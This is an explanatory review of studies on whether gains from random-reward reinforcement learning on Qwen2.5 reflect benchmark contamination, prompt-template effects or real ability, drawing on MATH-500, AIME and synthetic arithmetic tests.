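# Data contamination in Qwen2.5 and the MATH-500 gains from random rewards

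## Why random rewards seemed to improve Qwen2.5 at mathematics

Qwen2.5 is a family of language models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in September 2024. Its weights are public, so anyone can download a model and train it further. By 2025, academic researchers usually used Qwen2.5 to study reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that a Qwen2.5 model gained more than 20 percentage points on a standard mathematics test after training that rewarded its outputs at random.

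A month later, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the cause was contamination, meaning that the test's problems and answers were in the web text Alibaba had trained the model on. On this account, training with random rewards only helped the model reproduce them. Other groups have since proposed other causes, and *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis from October 2026, still treats the question as open.

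### How the training works

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes later. The model writes a solution to a problem with a known answer, and a program returns 1 if the model's final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. The method is cheap because it needs no human grader and no second model trained to judge solutions.

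The studies discussed here mostly use an RLVR algorithm called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. For each problem the model samples a group of answers, known as rollouts; Shao and colleagues used 16. GRPO then gives each rollout an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the correct rollouts and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages. If all 16 rollouts are correct or all 16 are wrong, the rewards are all the same and the problem has no effect on the update. Another rule, called clipping, removes the incentive to change a token's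 probability by more than a set ratio in one update.

If a coin flip replaces the checking program, every rollout has an expected advantage of zero, whether its answer is right or wrong. This is because GRPO subtracts the mean reward, so the advantages within a group still sum to zero, and the coin flip doesn't depend on the answer. The same is true for a good model that writes mostly correct answers. Most of the rewarded answers are then correct, but so are most of the penalised ones, as Shao and colleagues point out, and the two effects cancel.

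Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) make the same point more generally. Under a random reward, every version of the model earns the same on average, so no change to the model can count as an improvement. A single run may still drift because its random rewards happen to favour some answers over others, but the average over many runs should stay flat.

### What Shao and colleagues found

MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems from the test part of MATH, a dataset that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. In one problem, the solver must find the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3) in simplest radical form, which is 3√13. The answers are short and a program can check them, so the set suits RLVR well. The problems had also been on the public web for more than three years when Qwen2.5 came out.

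Qwen2.5-7B is a general model with 7 billion parameters. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Math-7B by training it further on mathematics. Each model has a base version, which has only learned to continue text, and an Instruct version, which Alibaba also trained to answer requests in a dialogue. Most of the argument is about the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Shao and colleagues trained this model with GRPO for 300 steps on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems separate from the test set. They kept everything constant except the rule for assigning rewards. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

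| Reward | A rollout earns 1 if | Gain (points) | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | its answer is correct | 29.1 | 78.5% |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the most common of 64 earlier answers from the untrained model | 27.1 | 76.5% |
| Incorrect label | its answer matches a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 | 73.5% |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 | 70.8% |
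| Format | it contains a filled-in answer box, whatever the content | 13.8 | 63.2% |

Most of these rewards took effect within the first 50 steps, while the random reward worked more slowly. The model eventually gained some 15 to 20 points even when the probability of a reward was 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001 rather than 0.5. When the probability was zero, nothing changed, as follows from the formula.

The result for incorrect labels has two plausible explanations. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong labels are close to the right answer, so rewarding them also rewards largely sound reasoning. A rollout must also give an answer that the program can read before it can match any label, right or wrong, so the reward favors readable answers. Neither explanation applies to the random reward, which doesn't depend on the rollout's text, so most of the later debate has been about the random reward.

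The exact gains warrant some caution because they changed between reports. In May 2025, Nathan Lambert, a co-author, reported 15.8 points for random rewards and 19.8 for format rewards in the Interconnects newsletter post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. The June paper reported 21.4 points for random rewards and 13.8 for format rewards. These experiments probably can't support a ranking of the spurious rewards (those that carry little or no information about correctness, or misleading information).

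The effect also depended on the model. Shao and colleagues repeated the training on eight more models: two general Qwen2.5 models, four from Meta's Llama 3 family, and two versions of OLMo2, which the Allen Institute for AI publishes together with its training data. Both general Qwen2.5 models improved clearly under every reward except the random one, which helped less reliably, especially with small models. Spurious rewards nearly always left the non-Qwen models' scores flat or lowered them. Both OLMo2 models stayed roughly flat under these rewards and improved significantly only with ground-truth rewards. Three models that had already been through reinforcement learning, two of them Qwen Instruct models, barely changed under almost every reward, including ground truth.

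This pattern mattered for other research because many groups had tested new training methods only on Qwen2.5. Shao and colleagues examined two published methods. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a model on the test problems without their answers and rewards it for agreeing with its own current majority vote. One-shot RL trains a model on a single problem with a correct label. Both methods worked consistently on the Qwen models but usually produced no gain on the Llama and OLMo2 models.

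Shao and colleagues did not tune these replications to each model, though. They did not search widely for suitable TTRL settings on the new models, and they used the same single training problem for every model in the one-shot runs, although the inventors of one-shot RL had advised that different models may need different problems. They also left out one term of the original training objective. Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8% in their one-shot run, while the checkpoint the inventors released scored 71.2%, which shows how much such choices can matter. Some of the failures on Llama and OLMo2 may therefore come from settings that suited Qwen better.

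The first version of *Spurious Rewards* left the mechanism to future work. In the February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues put more weight on clipping as the cause and added that such gains need not reflect improved capability. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 advises researchers to run spurious rewards as a control whenever they test a new method.

### The starting score

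The gain of 21.4 points is only as informative as the 49.4% baseline it is measured from, and that baseline depends heavily on how the model is prompted.

Dialogue models are designed to take input in a chat template, which puts fixed system and user markers around the user's text. An Instruct model's later training uses this format throughout. According to Wu and colleagues, a base model has not been trained on it, so the template puts the model at a disadvantage before any reinforcement learning begins. They tested the models before this training, with and without the template, using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token.

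| Untrained model | With template | Without template | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 50.6% | 72.2% | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 40.0% | 67.6% | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 82.2% | 83.6% | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.2% | 72.8% | 0.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.8% | 43.6% | 4.8 |

The template lowers the scores of the two Qwen base models by more than 20 points each and those of the Instruct models only a little, which fits the explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also scored lower with the template when its answers were sampled, averaging 48.8% with it and 68.5% without it over 16 answers per problem, so greedy decoding does not explain the drop.

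Shao and colleagues' model gained 21.4 points after 300 steps of training on random rewards, rising from 49.4% to 70.8%. The untrained model does about as well without the template, scoring 72.2%. A score near 70% on a test of 500 problems has a standard error of about 2 points, so the two results are indistinguishable.

The comparison is somewhat loose because the two groups used different evaluation software, and Wu and colleagues capped each answer at 4,096 tokens. Shao and colleagues also smoothed their final scores over ten training steps, but not their starting score. Still, Wu and colleagues found the same thing when they repeated the training in their own set-up. They marked the untrained score of 72.2% on the resulting curves, and the gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B largely converged to it. They read this as adaptation to the template and as a sign of recall from memory. The first reading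 follows from the numbers, but the second doesn't, because an untrained score of 72.2% could come from memory, skill or both.

Shao and colleagues had themselves noticed how sensitive the model was to its prompt. It scored 49.4% with Qwen's default prompt and 63.2% with one from another training project, SimpleRL-Zoo. The highest score, 68.8%, came from a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin that typesetters use as filler. In a separate post, the Spurious Rewards team asked whether this 19.4-point gain, which involved no training, was a feature or a bug. Not every irrelevant prompt has this effect. Readable formatting explains little of the gain, since the share of answers that the grading program could parse rose only from 78.9% to 84.1%.

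A more sensible prompt raises the score further. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, the paper that introduced one-shot RL, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) put their single training problem in the prompt as a worked example, without changing the model's weights. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 51.0% to 75.4%. When Shao and colleagues trained the model on the same problem, its score rose from 49.4%, also to 75.4%. Wang and colleagues say the starting scores are probably low in part because about 20% of the untrained model's answers to MATH-500 trail off into repetition and may never state a result. For Llama3.2-3B-Instruct the share is about 2%.

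Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, including *Spurious Rewards* and the one-shot paper. They compared the reported starting scores with Alibaba's own figures and with the standardised measurements in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). In most of the seven, the reported starting score was far too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than a properly measured untrained one. They list mundane causes, such as the wrong answer format, poor parsing, unsuitable sampling temperatures and short output limits.

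Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a digest of the paper on the chip company's research blog, subtracts roughly 15 points from each gain to correct for this. That leaves about 5 points for random rewards, 10 for incorrect labels, 15 for ground truth and none for format. Against Wu and colleagues' stricter baseline of 72.2%, random rewards give no gain and ground-truth rewards give about 6 points.

This subtraction assumes that the better evaluation would raise only the untrained model's score. If it raised the trained model's score just as much, the gain would remain. Running one evaluation on both sets of weights would test this. Shao and colleagues came close to doing so when they trained and tested the model under several prompts. Runs that began at 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2% ended at similar scores, so the gain was smaller when the starting score was higher. This is good evidence that much of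 the reported improvement was recovery from a bad prompt. Qwen Pilot (2026), by Alibaba's own researchers, later found that base models reason more stably during reinforcement learning when the prompt matches the format of their earlier training.

Oertell and colleagues separately questioned whether the random-reward gain is dependable. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH problems with four algorithms. Two of them, RLoo and REBEL, closely follow the true gradient of expected reward, and under random rewards the model's score stayed flat, as expected in theory. The other two, GRPO and its predecessor PPO, depart from that gradient because they use shortcuts such as clipping and normalisation. With these two, scores changed considerably, and under GRPO the model improved with one random seed and got worse with another.

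They then tested the algorithms on a problem without language, a choice between two options with equal average rewards. GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start, while the plain gradient method REINFORCE did not. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises Oertell and colleagues as attributing the gains to both algorithmic heuristics and evaluation artefacts. The experiments provide evidence about the heuristics, while the case for evaluation artefacts rests mainly on the baseline comparisons above.

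### Two hypotheses

The template explains where much of the gain came from, but not why the effect of the rewards depended on the model. In Wu and colleagues' replication, random rewards and incorrect labels raised the Qwen base model's score, left the Qwen Instruct model's score about the same, and eventually made Llama3.1-8B-Instruct worse. A signal with no information should not affect these models differently, so the difference must come from what each had learned before.

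Wu and colleagues considered two explanations. The first is contamination. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on a huge crawl of the web, including GitHub repositories that store benchmark problems next to their official solutions. If MATH-500 was in that crawl, a spurious reward might only prompt the model to retrieve answers it had memorised. The second explanation is that Qwen2.5 is better at mathematics than Llama, and good enough that even noisy updates appear to help.

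Both explanations could be true of the same model, and neither has to hold for every model. For instance, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, later obtained gains from random rewards with OLMo models on synthetic problems, where a leaked test cannot be the reason.

For Qwen2.5, however, the two hypotheses predict different results on problems that the model cannot have seen. If capacity is the cause, random rewards should raise scores on these problems too, because capacity does not depend on whether a problem is old or new. If memorised answers are the cause, the gain from random rewards should disappear because the model has no answers to retrieve, while correct rewards should still raise scores.

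## Testing for memorised problems by cutting them short

Alibaba has not published Qwen2.5's pretraining data, so Wu and colleagues could not search it for MATH-500 problems. Instead, they gave each model the beginning of a benchmark problem and checked whether it could write the rest.

### How the test works

Wu and colleagues cut a problem to its first 80, 60 or 40%. They give the model only this fragment, without the chat template, and the model continues it by greedy decoding.

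The completion rate is the share of problems whose missing text the model reproduces exactly. A less strict measure, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words shared, in the same order, by the model's continuation and the true ending. ROUGE-L is hard to interpret alone because mathematical questions resemble each other. On problems newer than the model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still averages about 33 out of 100 when given the first 60% of each problem, with no exact matches.

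Partial-prompt answer accuracy is the share of fragments for which the continuation contains the correct final answer. A model can produce the correct answer by restoring the question and then solving it, by remembering the answer, or by luck.

The first 40% of one MATH-500 problem reads "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", exactly as in the original, and then worked out the correct answer, 7 (n must divide 24, which has seven divisors above 1). Llama3.1-8B turned the same fragment into a multiple-choice question about divisors and answered 16. The fragment gives no hint of powers of 2 or the number 24, so Qwen2.5-7B had almost certainly seen this problem before.

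### What the models reproduced

Wu and colleagues ran the test on six benchmarks. AMC and AIME are American school competitions, MinervaMath dates from 2022, and the version of LiveMathBench they used dates from May 2025. These are the completion rates when the models see 60% of each problem:

| Benchmark | Problems | Older than Qwen2.5? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | yes | 54.6% | 3.8% |
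| AMC | 83 | yes | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | yes | 20.0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | yes | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | no | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | no | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 39.2% of the MATH-500 problems when given only 40% of their text. The general model, Qwen2.5-7B, completed 8.2% when given 40% and 21.2% when given 60%.

The two AIME rows are the best-matched comparison because the contest keeps the same style from year to year. Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored 6 of 30 problems from 2024 and none from 2025. These numbers are small, but *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu et al., 2025) repeated the test and reported 9 of 30 for 2024 and none for 2025. It reported a completion rate of 41.2% for the same model on MATH-500, compared with 54.6% in the original test, so the exact figure evidently depends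 on details of the set-up.

Tu and colleagues also checked whether Qwen models are good at finishing questions in general. Given the first 80% of each question in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 12.5% of them and the Llama model completed 19.9%. Qwen's advantage on MATH-500 therefore does not come from a general skill at completing text, although formulaic mathematics problems may be easier to finish than factual questions.

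Qwen3, the generation after Qwen2.5, shows the same pattern. Wu and colleagues gave its base models the first 60% of each problem, and the models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters completed 21.8%, 32.0% and 43.6% of MATH-500 problems, but none from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. Some of this may come from training on text generated by Qwen2.5 models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba used Qwen2.5-Math and other models to generate trillions of tokens of pretraining text for Qwen3, and a model that has memorised a benchmark could reproduce parts of it in that text.

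### Endings that a model can guess

A model can complete a problem exactly without having memorised it. Given the first 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7% of them exactly and Llama3.1-8B completed 10%, although both models are older than the contest. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", and those may be the only words left to guess.

*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often this happens by giving seven models shortened versions of 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026. When given the first 80% of a problem, the models reproduced the rest exactly in 8.6% of attempts. They never did so when given 60% or 40%, in 420 attempts at each length. The 60% results of Wu and colleagues are therefore much more reliable than their 80% results.

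MATH-500 may contain more guessable endings than AIME because many of its problems are short. When MATH-500 problems are cut at the 60% mark, 36% of them have eight words or fewer left to complete. Llama3.1-8B's completion rate of 3.8% roughly indicates how many endings a model can guess, and it is far below Qwen's 54.6%.

The length of the ending matters most for tests that use ROUGE-L. Anand flagged a problem as possibly memorised when its ROUGE-L score reached 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this flagged 31.5% of the problems with at most eight words left and 5.5% of those with 25 or more. Length may also help explain the low rate on MinervaMath, whose endings are about twice as long as those of MATH-500. The 0.4% in the table is therefore weak evidence that Qwen2.5 never saw MinervaMath.

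Stock phrases such as "Express your answer as a common fraction" explained only 21% of Anand's flags. More often, the ending could be inferred from the fragment, for instance because the last words repeated a quantity already defined there. Anand therefore kept a flag only if models from other families did badly on the same problem. This cut the flag rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6% to 11.4%, and the rates for models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family to between 0.6% and 1.6%.

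The 11.4% may be too low. The comparison group included Qwen3 models and models built on Qwen2.5-Math, so the count would exclude any problem that most of them had also memorised. Anand also did not test base models, which recite far more.

### Did the models also see the answers?

Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly and Llama3.1-8B answered 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, the figures were 2.0% and 1.0%. Wu and colleagues present the gap between the models on MATH-500 as a sign of contamination. But Llama3.1-8B solves only 1.6% of the complete problems in this set-up, so its low score on fragments is very weak evidence about what it has memorised.

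The Instruct models are a fairer pair, since both can solve a good part of MATH-500 when they see all of it:

| Model | Complete problem | First 60% | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.6% | 15.0% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6% | 31.8% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 72.2% | 53.6% | 74% |

The two Instruct models keep a similar share of their accuracy, so this measure hardly separates Qwen from Llama, and only the Qwen base model stands out.

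Even its 53.6% does not require memorised answers. The base model restored 54.6% of the questions and solves 72.2% of complete problems. If the restored questions were of average difficulty, the model would score about 39% by solving them. Remembered answers could account for the remaining 14 points or so, but the restored questions may also be easier than average, a slightly altered question can have the same answer, and some answers will be right by chance.

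Individual responses give stronger evidence of memorisation. One AIME 2024 problem asks for the number of triples of nonnegative integers that add up to 300 and satisfy a second, more complicated equation. Given only the first 40% of the problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored both equations, including the constant 6,000,000. It then wrote a Python program to search for the triples and gave the correct answer, 601, as the program's output, although the program was never run. The response contains no derivation of 601, so the number probably came from memory. Wu and colleagues take such responses as a sign that the training data contained problems together with worked solutions.

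A few chosen examples can't show how common this is, but the AIME scores are consistent with them. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 4 of the 30 problems correctly whether it was given the whole problem or only 80, 60 or 40% of it. On AIME 2025, it answered 5 correctly when given the complete problems and none when given 60% of each. Overall, there is strong evidence that the model was trained on the questions. The evidence that it was also trained on the answers is good for some problems but unclear for most.

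### What Alibaba says it filtered out

Alibaba tried to keep MATH out of the training data. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that looks for runs of 13 words shared with a test problem, after removing irrelevant punctuation and symbols. Alibaba used it to screen the pretraining data for problems from benchmarks "such as" GSM8K (a set of school word problems) and MATH. The report mentions AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 only for later training stages. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), on a sister model for programming, describes a stricter rule that removes any text sharing 10 consecutive words with a test set, and it also mentions MATH.

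The completion rates suggest that the filter for Qwen2.5-Math missed a lot of contaminated text. One possible reason is the filter's second condition, which counts a text as contaminated only if the longest common subsequence exceeds a ratio of 0.6. An additional requirement can only let more text through, though Yang and colleagues say this one reduces the number of missed cases. A long web page containing a single test problem might pass, depending on how Alibaba calculated the ratio, which the report does not explain. Qwen2.5-Math also inherited whatever the general Qwen2.5 models had memorised.

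Filters of this kind also miss paraphrased or translated problems, as *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, acknowledges. This matters for Qwen2.5-Math because Alibaba used a language model to extract and refine existing questions and answers for the pretraining data. A reworded copy could teach a model the answer to a test problem, though it could not explain word-for-word recall.

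The MATH dataset also has near-duplicates across its training and test parts. A training problem asks for the remainder when 1 + 2 + … + 10 is divided by 8, and a test problem asks for the remainder when the same sum is divided by 9. Yang and colleagues found many such pairs and removed the training versions. Any they missed could have taught the model most of a test problem's wording without a leak of the test itself. Exact matching catches the difference only if the changed number is in the part cut from the prompt. However, these pairs would not usually reveal the test answer (the remainders here are 7 and 1), and they can't explain the recall of AIME and AMC problems.

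### When the test finds nothing

A low completion rate is weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated, because later training can suppress recitation. Wu and colleagues found that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model completed 43.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while the version Alibaba trained further for dialogue and reasoning completed 7.4%. Anand found a rate of 2.6% for a model DeepSeek built by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Such a model may still benefit from what its base version memorised, although Anand's results don't prove that it does.

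Other detection methods have similar trouble. Wang, Li and colleagues showed in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) that even brief GRPO training weakens the signals most detectors use. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing detectors do little better than guessing when the leak happens during reinforcement learning itself. The truncation test may not work at all on commercial chat models. *KMMMU* (2026), which introduces a Korean benchmark with images, reports mostly refusals or loose continuations from the three it tested.

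The base models therefore give a more reliable comparison between Qwen2.5 and Llama. Llama3.1-8B has had no dialogue training that could hide memorised problems, so its rate of 3.8% is better evidence that the model is uncontaminated than a low rate from an Instruct version would be.

### From memorised problems to the gain from training

Qwen2.5 memorised much of MATH-500, but this does not yet show that memorisation caused the gain from random rewards. The test measures models before reinforcement learning, and Wu and colleagues do not report whether the gain came mainly from problems the model could recite.

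A model can have seen the test problems in training and still not gain from spurious rewards. Anand took a 25-word passage from the middle of each of the 219 MATH-500 problems that were long enough, and found 77 of the passages in OLMo2's public training data. Some of these matches may come from the near-identical training problems, but much of the benchmark's text was evidently there. Yet the OLMo2 models' scores stayed roughly flat when Shao and colleagues trained them with spurious rewards. If contamination explains the Qwen result, Qwen2.5 must have memorised the problems more thoroughly than OLMo2 did, or seen them with their solutions more often.

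The order of training makes this plausible. *Olmo 3* (2025), which covers the successor to OLMo2, concentrated filtering on the later part of pretraining because earlier studies had found that models memorise most strongly near the end. Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining ended with more than a trillion tokens of mathematical text, from sources that included exam questions and code repositories. This fits its completion rate on MATH-500, which was 54.6%, compared with 21.2% for the general Qwen2.5-7B.

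Random rewards also helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B more reliably than the general models, as expected if contamination explains the gains. But the extra training also made Qwen2.5-Math-7B better at mathematics, so comparing it with the general models on MATH-500 can't separate memorisation from ability.

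## RandomCalculation: the same training on problems no model has seen

To separate memory from ability, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems Qwen2.5 could not have memorised. They named the resulting benchmark RandomCalculation and repeated the reinforcement learning on it.

### Building the problems

The program starts with the integers from 0 to 100 and with fractions, squares and cubes made from them. It joins these elements by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and each of these operations counts as one step. To make a five-step expression, it takes two shorter expressions whose steps add up to four and joins them with a random operation. Every problem opens with the same instruction to evaluate the expression step by step and put the final value in a box. There are 20 sets of 1,000 problems, one for each length from 1 to 20 steps.

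One of the five-step problems is:

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

The answer is 8586.000365, to six decimal places.

Qwen2.5 can't have memorised a meaningful share of such problems. Six integers and five operations allow about 10¹⁵ expressions, even without fractions, powers or brackets, and Wu and colleagues generated their problems after Qwen2.5 came out. The model has certainly seen the parts, such as 45² = 2025, and has had plenty of practice at arithmetic. Mao and colleagues argue that a model is still generalising when it applies a familiar procedure to a new problem, however many similar problems it has seen.

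Before any reinforcement learning, the Qwen2.5 models' accuracy with the chat template fell gradually as the expressions got longer. Without the template, accuracy peaked on three-step expressions and then declined.

### The graded reward

The usual reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else works badly here. Most answers are long decimals that a model almost never matches exactly, so nearly every rollout would earn 0 and GRPO would rarely change the model. Wu and colleagues therefore gave partial credit for close answers:

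r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + e), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the true answer, and e is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Half of the reward depends on the absolute error and is gone once the answer is off by 1 or more. The other half depends on the error relative to the size of the true answer. For the five-step problem above, the formula gives these rewards:

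| Model's answer | Lost for absolute error | Lost for relative error | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8586 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 | 0.9998 |
| 8590 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.4998 |
| 4293 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first row shows a weakness of this reward. Since 45² + 81² is exactly 8586, a model could ignore the middle term, carry out only one of the five steps, and still earn almost the full reward. Skipping steps probably earns less on most expressions, but the average reward still isn't the same as accuracy. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the answers are right and half are far off, or that all of them are slightly wrong.

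### The training runs

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on the five-step and ten-step sets, using 700 problems from each for training and 300 for validation. They did the same with Llama3.1-8B-Instruct for comparison.

The researchers also needed an estimate of the best the untrained model could do. They used Max@16, the highest reward among 16 answers sampled from that model. A common measure is the share of problems a model solves at least once in 16 attempts, but that requires a perfect reward, which is almost impossible on these problems. If a trained model scores above Max@16, the training has probably done more than make its better answers more frequent. Max@16 is not a true ceiling, since the best of 100 samples would usually score higher than the best of 16.

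With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and exceeded its Max@16 score. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model learned to extend its accurate single-step arithmetic to longer calculations. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did not exceed its Max@16 score, even with correct rewards.

Random rewards and incorrect labels left Qwen2.5-Math-7B at its starting level or gave it small, unstable gains. Wu and colleagues attribute these gains to the model learning the answer format. The gains faded when the problems grew from five steps to ten. Under the same rewards, Llama finished below its untrained score with greedy decoding.

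An inverted reward, which is high when the correct reward is low, made performance collapse quickly. This confirms that the training responded to its reward signal, but it reveals little about random rewards, because an inverted reward carries as much information as a correct one.

### Does this rule out ability as the cause?

Wu and colleagues say these results rule out the capacity hypothesis, that random rewards help Qwen2.5 because it is good at mathematics. Their best argument is the comparison with Llama. Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned more than Llama from correct rewards on these problems, so its greater ability did apply to them, but random rewards still did not help it much.

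RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in the skills it tests as well as in contamination. Its long expressions require precise calculation, while many competition problems need little arithmetic once the right method is found. Training that brings out a useful approach to competition problems might therefore not help a model work through a chain of divisions.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting accuracy also differs between RandomCalculation and MATH-500. Chen and colleagues expect random rewards to help a model more when it already answers most problems correctly. Under that version of the capacity hypothesis, gains should fade as expressions get longer and harder, which is what happened. Wu and colleagues trained only on five-step and ten-step expressions. Runs on easier expressions, where the model does about as well as on MATH-500, would have been a better test.

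The chat template also matters here, because it lowered the model's starting score on MATH-500 and much of the gain came from recovering that loss. If the template lowers arithmetic scores less, training with random rewards has less to recover, whether or not the model has memorised anything.

Finally, the training problems changed along with the test. In the MATH-500 experiments, the model trained on varied problems from DeepScaleR, whereas here it trained on 700 expressions like those in the test. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, found that the choice of training prompts alone can determine whether random rewards raise scores. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards on 100 DeepScaleR problems, its scores on MATH and AMC rose. When they used 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations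 with chatbots, the MATH score barely improved and the AMC score fell. The tests were equally contaminated in both runs, so the absence of a gain doesn't necessarily mean that the model had no memorised answers.

The graded formula doesn't affect the random reward, which Wu and colleagues define as a coin toss. It does change how they measure progress, because the RandomCalculation curves show average reward while the MATH-500 curves show accuracy.

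A better-controlled experiment would train one model with random rewards on DeepScaleR and test it on both old and new problems of the same kind. Shao and colleagues had already run a similar experiment using two years of the AIME.

### AIME 2024 and AIME 2025

Shao and colleagues tested their trained models on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 problems date from after the knowledge cutoff of every model in the study. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points from ground-truth rewards, 10.3 from format rewards, and 10.2 each from incorrect labels and random rewards. On AIME 2025, ground-truth rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the spurious gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

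This comparison keeps the model, the training and the type of problem the same, so it is better matched than the one between MATH-500 and RandomCalculation. It favours contamination as the explanation, because the gain was smaller on problems the model could not have seen.

The template affects this comparison too, as the untrained model's scores from Wu and colleagues show. These are averages over 16 answers per problem:

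| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with template | 11.5% | 3.5% |
| Untrained, without template | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| Difference (points) | 6.9 | 3.3 |
| Gain from random rewards in Shao and colleagues (points) | 10.2 | between −0.4 and 4.5 |

Removing the template alone gives about two thirds of the AIME 2024 gain and an improvement on AIME 2025 within the range Shao and colleagues reported. The two groups used different evaluation set-ups, so these comparisons are rough. The rest of the AIME 2024 gain is about 3 points, or one problem out of 30.

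Memory is still part of the explanation. When the untrained model saw only the first 60% of each AIME 2024 problem, without the template, it still averaged 14.6%, so most of its 18.3% on the full problems probably came from remembered answers. On the same test with AIME 2025, it averaged 0.8%. Overcoming the template would therefore help more on AIME 2024, where the model had answers to remember.

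The 2025 contest may also have been harder for these models. With the template, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 6.3% on AIME 2024 and 0.4% on AIME 2025, although Llama shows little sign of having memorised either. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct averaged 12.5% and 10.6%, a smaller difference. Each contest has only 30 problems, so a few unusually easy ones can produce gaps of this size.

### Gains on new problems

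The strongest evidence against contamination as a general explanation comes from Mao and colleagues, who published in September 2026. They worked mainly with OLMo-2-7B, whose developers released checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from many points in its training. The checkpoints cover the main part of pretraining, mostly on web text, and a later stage called mid-training, which used a smaller and more carefully chosen mixture of data.

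A program generated arithmetic word problems from templates, 800 for training and 200 for evaluation. A typical problem is to work out how much change a customer gets. Mao and colleagues trained each checkpoint for 500 steps with coin-toss rewards and repeated this with eight random seeds.

Early in pretraining, even correct rewards barely improved accuracy. By the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from a starting score of 2.5%, while random rewards raised it by only 4.3 points. After another 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from a starting score of 13.5%. Four of the eight random-reward runs ended between 59% and 77.5%, and the other four between 2.5% and 17.5%.

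The best of the 12 mid-training checkpoints gained 26.8 points on average, and the worst lost 11.8. Only three had average gains of more than 10 points. Mao and colleagues ran 32 seeds at the last checkpoint. Three runs gained more than 10 points, 15 ended with an accuracy of 5% or less, and accuracy fell by 6.6 points on average.

Given this spread, the flat results on RandomCalculation may have missed an effect if random rewards help in only some runs and few runs were done. Even eight runs without a gain are compatible with random rewards helping in up to 37% of runs, at the 95% confidence level.

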